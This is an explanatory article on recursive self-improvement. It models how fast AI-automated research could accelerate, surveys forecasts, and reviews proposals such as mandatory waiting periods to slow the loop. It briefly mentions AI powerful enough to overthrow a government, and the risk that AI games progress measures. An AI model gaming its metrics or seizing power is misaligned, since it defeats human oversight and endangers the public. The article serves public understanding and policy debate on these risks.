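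In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that models can't yet build their successors without people but could become "capable of it in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

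Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and AI does all of its research. Its software efficiency is the amount of AI work it gets from each chip. When the AI doubles that efficiency, the same chips can do twice as much research. But the next doubling takes more research than the last, because the easiest improvements have already been made.

The outcome depends on a number that researchers call *r*, which is how many times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles once. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. The AI researchers also work twice as fast as they did before, so the time for each doubling changes by a factor of

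2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*)

If *r* is 1.2, each doubling requires 1.78 times as much research as the last. That research is done at twice the speed, so the doubling takes 0.89 times as long and progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling requires 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long, so progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting faster.

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient.

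| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 7.2 years | 27 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | About 10 days | 1.7 years |

If *r* stayed at 1.2, the formula would give infinitely many doublings within 4.6 years. That can't happen, so *r* has to fall or something else has to slow the loop before then. An *r* above 1 means that progress would start to accelerate, but it doesn't determine how far progress would go.

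The formula also assumes that AI does all the research, including the parts that need judgement, and that twice as much AI labor produces twice as much research. But a thousand copies of the same model might duplicate one another's work. Most importantly, the formula assumes that there are always enough chips to run experiments without delay.

### What past progress suggests about *r*

Most published estimates point to acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. Eth and Davidson also concluded in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns without additional chips.

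These estimates are uncertain. Eth and Davidson's paper and a follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, both draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The data are limited and come from a period when people did the research and computing power grew every year, which makes it hard to separate the researchers' contribution to progress from that of the added computing power. The uncertainty matters because a fairly small error in *r* can change the prediction from a process that speeds up to one that slows down.

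*r* already measures how fast ideas get harder to find, so this is a separate objection to the loop only if it will happen faster in future than it has so far. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by including the distance to the effective limits of software in their model, though nobody knows how far away those limits are. If AI software approaches the most efficient design possible, few doublings remain and *r* has to fall below 1.

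### Experiments need chips

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily extra research labor can replace that computing power, using two models that give opposite results. In the baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so a company with fixed chips and much more AI labor could keep accelerating. The other model accounts for frontier experiments needing more computing power as the largest AI models grow. Its estimated elasticity of substitution is close to zero, which means that extra labor achieves almost nothing without extra chips.

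One formula from Greenblatt, an intermediate case, gives labor an exponent of 0.55 and computing power 0.45, so doubling the labor on fixed chips makes research only 1.46 times as fast. Progress then accelerates only if *r* is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8, near the top of Ho and Whitfill's range. With an *r* of 1.2, each doubling would take 1.22 times as long as the last. This calculation treats *r* as the return on labor and computing power combined, which may not match how every published estimate defines it.

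Whether automated AI research can keep speeding itself up depends mainly on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. The training method Muon carried over from a tiny language model to large ones, but the Claude agents' method for supervising a stronger model didn't transfer cleanly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence on computing power mixed and says it is unclear whether the cost of experiments has to rise with the cost of the largest training runs.

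Better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If an improvement halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Companies can also buy more chips, as they do now, but the loop would then continue only as fast as chip factories and power stations allowed.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the computing power that runs the AI researchers from the computing power for their experiments and for training the next model. A company that runs a million AI researchers has fewer chips left to test their ideas, so it would have to divide its chips carefully even if no single use was a bottleneck. The paper also lists data as a possible bottleneck.

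### Training takes time

Training a new model from scratch takes months. If each generation took three months, there could be at most four generations a year, however quickly AI researchers came up with ideas. Eth and Davidson consider this a real obstacle but think there are workarounds.

Developers can improve a model between large training runs by giving it more reinforcement learning, building a better scaffold, or making it cheaper to run. Each of these can make the AI researchers more productive. Developers can also use better algorithms to train the same model faster, instead of training a larger one. Training time therefore limits how suddenly progress can jump more than it limits progress over several years.

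### What if some research stays human?

The ceiling on a partial speed-up applies here too. If people still did a tenth of the research, the loop could speed research up to at most ten times its old pace. If AI took over half of that tenth, the limit would rise to twenty times.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how the limit set by human-only tasks moves as AI improves. Research consists of many tasks that all have to get done, some of which only people can do. A 1 percent advance in AI technology raises the amount of research that AI can do per chip by η percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. If μ were zero, AI would produce ever more code and experiments that waited for the same human decisions. AI research therefore can't keep speeding itself up if AI only becomes more efficient at the kinds of work it can already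 do. The model covers only this constraint and deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training.

The human share of AI research seems to be shrinking quickly. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude "led" more than 26 percent of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

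That extrapolation assumes the rest of the work is no harder to automate than the first quarter. The rest is probably harder, because the first quarter likely contains the clearest tasks and needs the least research taste. However, AI's research taste may improve too.

### Does progress on checkable tasks carry over?

METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks. If AI research improves AI only at such tasks, AI could keep speeding up its own progress in programming and mathematics while remaining poor at interior design and business strategy.

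Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thinks AI research is unusually easy to check. AI companies mainly want training recipes that work, and they can test a recipe by trying it, whereas mathematicians want to understand things, so a machine that settles conjectures gives them only part of what they want. He therefore thinks AI can help AI companies enormously without discovering any deep theory, by being persistent and connecting ideas from neighboring fields. One of his examples is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, told him that people could have invented it two years earlier from ideas that were already known.

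In a later episode, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered Cindy Wu's objection that the hard part is defining a measure of progress that AI can't game. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Learning methods also tend to be general. Researchers developed the transformer for translation and worked out reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, but both turned out to be useful in many other fields.

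Wu also argued that someone has to create the data and practice tasks that make AI better at fuzzier work. Patel answered with a study he ran with a Princeton student, which found that better data contributed more to progress in pre-training between 2019 and 2026 than better architectures did. Most of the gain came from filtering text and generating synthetic text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other subjects. But pre-training only teaches a model to predict text, and filtering text doesn't provide a way to judge floor plans, which reinforcement learning would need.

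Patel accepts that today's AI is narrow. He says GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos. He expects automated research to produce, in a single year, as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at practically everything, which is a good reason to think some of the progress would spread. It is a weaker reason to expect AI to match the best experts in every field soon afterwards, because progress so far has been uneven.

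### Forecasts from next year to 2040

Cotra reasons that the doubled pace at Anthropic will keep rising if better models make researchers faster and faster researchers produce better models sooner. If the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Cotra notes that this is much sooner than most outside researchers have projected. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that none of the factors slowing research get stronger as research speeds up. It also starts from METR's central estimate, and if the true speed-up is only 1.3 times, there would be much less acceleration to compound.

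Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, though he says it might take until 2028 or 2029 (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 2026). He expects progress to accelerate a lot after that, and thinks current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would disappear fairly quickly. Mowshowitz says the measured acceleration is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

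It is also ahead of what a related model assumed earlier in the year. Before METR's assessment, Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. With Kokotajlo's median settings, the AI Futures model put takeoff about two years after that point. Todd thought an intelligence explosion would probably come in three to four years if existing trends continued, and in one to two if they accelerated.

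Patel changed his forecast within about three months. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics influenced him most. AI won a gold medal at a school competition in 2025, and this autumn it solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous, in 88 hours. He treats this as a preview of AI research, but the comparison leaves out that checking a proof takes little computing power, while checking a training recipe may take thousands of chips.

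Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes this kind of objection. He accepts that the loop is possible but doubts that it could continue through many tenfold improvements with fixed computing power and roughly fixed data. He gives it a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

These dates differ partly because they refer to different milestones. Kokotajlo's 2027 is for automated AI research, Patel's 2030 is for matching experts in every field, and Erdil's 2040 is for full automation. On the same question, Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50 percent, that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Both think even a 20 percent chance calls for serious planning. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a one-in-three chance that AI powerful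 enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

These judgements come from people who have thought about the question for years, and most of them have read the same few pieces of evidence. The estimates of *r* are too uncertain to show which judgement is right.

### What forecasters expected in 2025

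Respondents to a small survey in August 2025 thought rapid acceleration was unlikely. For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of forecasting on general questions.

The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast. METR measured progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. For example, if a model uses twice the computing power of an earlier one, and its algorithms need half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. The forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

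| | AI experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outdoes people on month-long, open-ended research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The experts and superforecasters both thought that improvements made after the initial training were most likely to speed up, and that the growth of physical computing power probably wouldn't. Both groups also thought they would learn little from AI beating people at the day-long engineering tasks in RE-Bench, since many expected this by 2027 anyway. The experts thought threefold acceleration would become more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters were much more skeptical.

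The experts and superforecasters differed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use in one year. The experts' median estimates were above 18 percent for every event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5 percent. The gap did not close when they assumed a threefold acceleration.

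METR's finding at Anthropic a little over a year later doesn't settle the survey's question, because it covers one company over one year and measures progress with an index of test scores instead of effective compute. The pace would also have to keep rising after it doubled. To fit six years of progress into two, a company that moved at twice the old pace in the first year would have to move at four times the old pace in the second.

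But a threefold speedup may be closer than it looks, because the survey compares progress with 2018 to 2024, an earlier and probably slower period. Todd notes that Epoch AI sees a faster trend from early 2024, when METR's baseline for Anthropic begins. If progress was already 1.5 times as fast by then, doubling that pace would make it three times as fast as in 2018 to 2024.

Progress at Anthropic also seems to have sped up even though agents still do badly at open-ended research, the ability that the superforecasters considered most informative. That makes their 8 percent look low. The survey can't support a finer comparison because it had only 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

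### Proposals to slow the loop

In September, Amodei called for companies to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined possible legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still opposes stopping AI development altogether, which he calls infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

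The main speed limit is a waiting period. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new, much stronger model to help develop the next one. This would delay the step that makes the loop accelerate. Even if all other work took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year. The company could still use its older models for research during the wait, so the loop would slow but not stop.

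Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, which would still allow 26 generations a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. If self-improvement took six more generations to reach a dangerous level, as he imagines, 14-day waits would add 12 weeks in all, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Amodei calls the 14 days a first small step and says Anthropic may extend it.

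Anthropic has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times reports that this let the company move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

A company that waits alone risks falling behind. Anthropic gave this reason in February 2026 when it dropped a promise not to train models unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. In June it supported a pause only if several leading laboratories in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. Amodei now argues that only a law can make every company comply.

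David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the leading companies. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, particularly those anyone can download and alter.

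Sacks's argument is strongest against the plan's audits, risk assessments and resident evaluators, which could cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. It is weaker against the waiting period. Anthropic applies its own wait only to models that advance the frontier, so a startup adapting a small model would not have to wait under a similar law. The wait would hurt the leading companies most, because their rivals could use the time to catch up. Anthropic's motives are still open to question, since it went public in November and benefits from a reputation for safety.

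Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and want laboratories to prove their safeguards work before crossing each threshold. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until security and alignment are ready. Tadepalli favors restricting the computing power for research, which would work best if chips are the bottleneck.

Any such rule has to define what counts as AI-driven self-improvement, a question Lorica (2026) raises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A ban on letting a model design its successor would be easy to state, but Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a regulator would have to decide whether fixing a crash in the training software falls under the ban. In September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, but by early December Congress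 had passed no law to enforce any of these limits.
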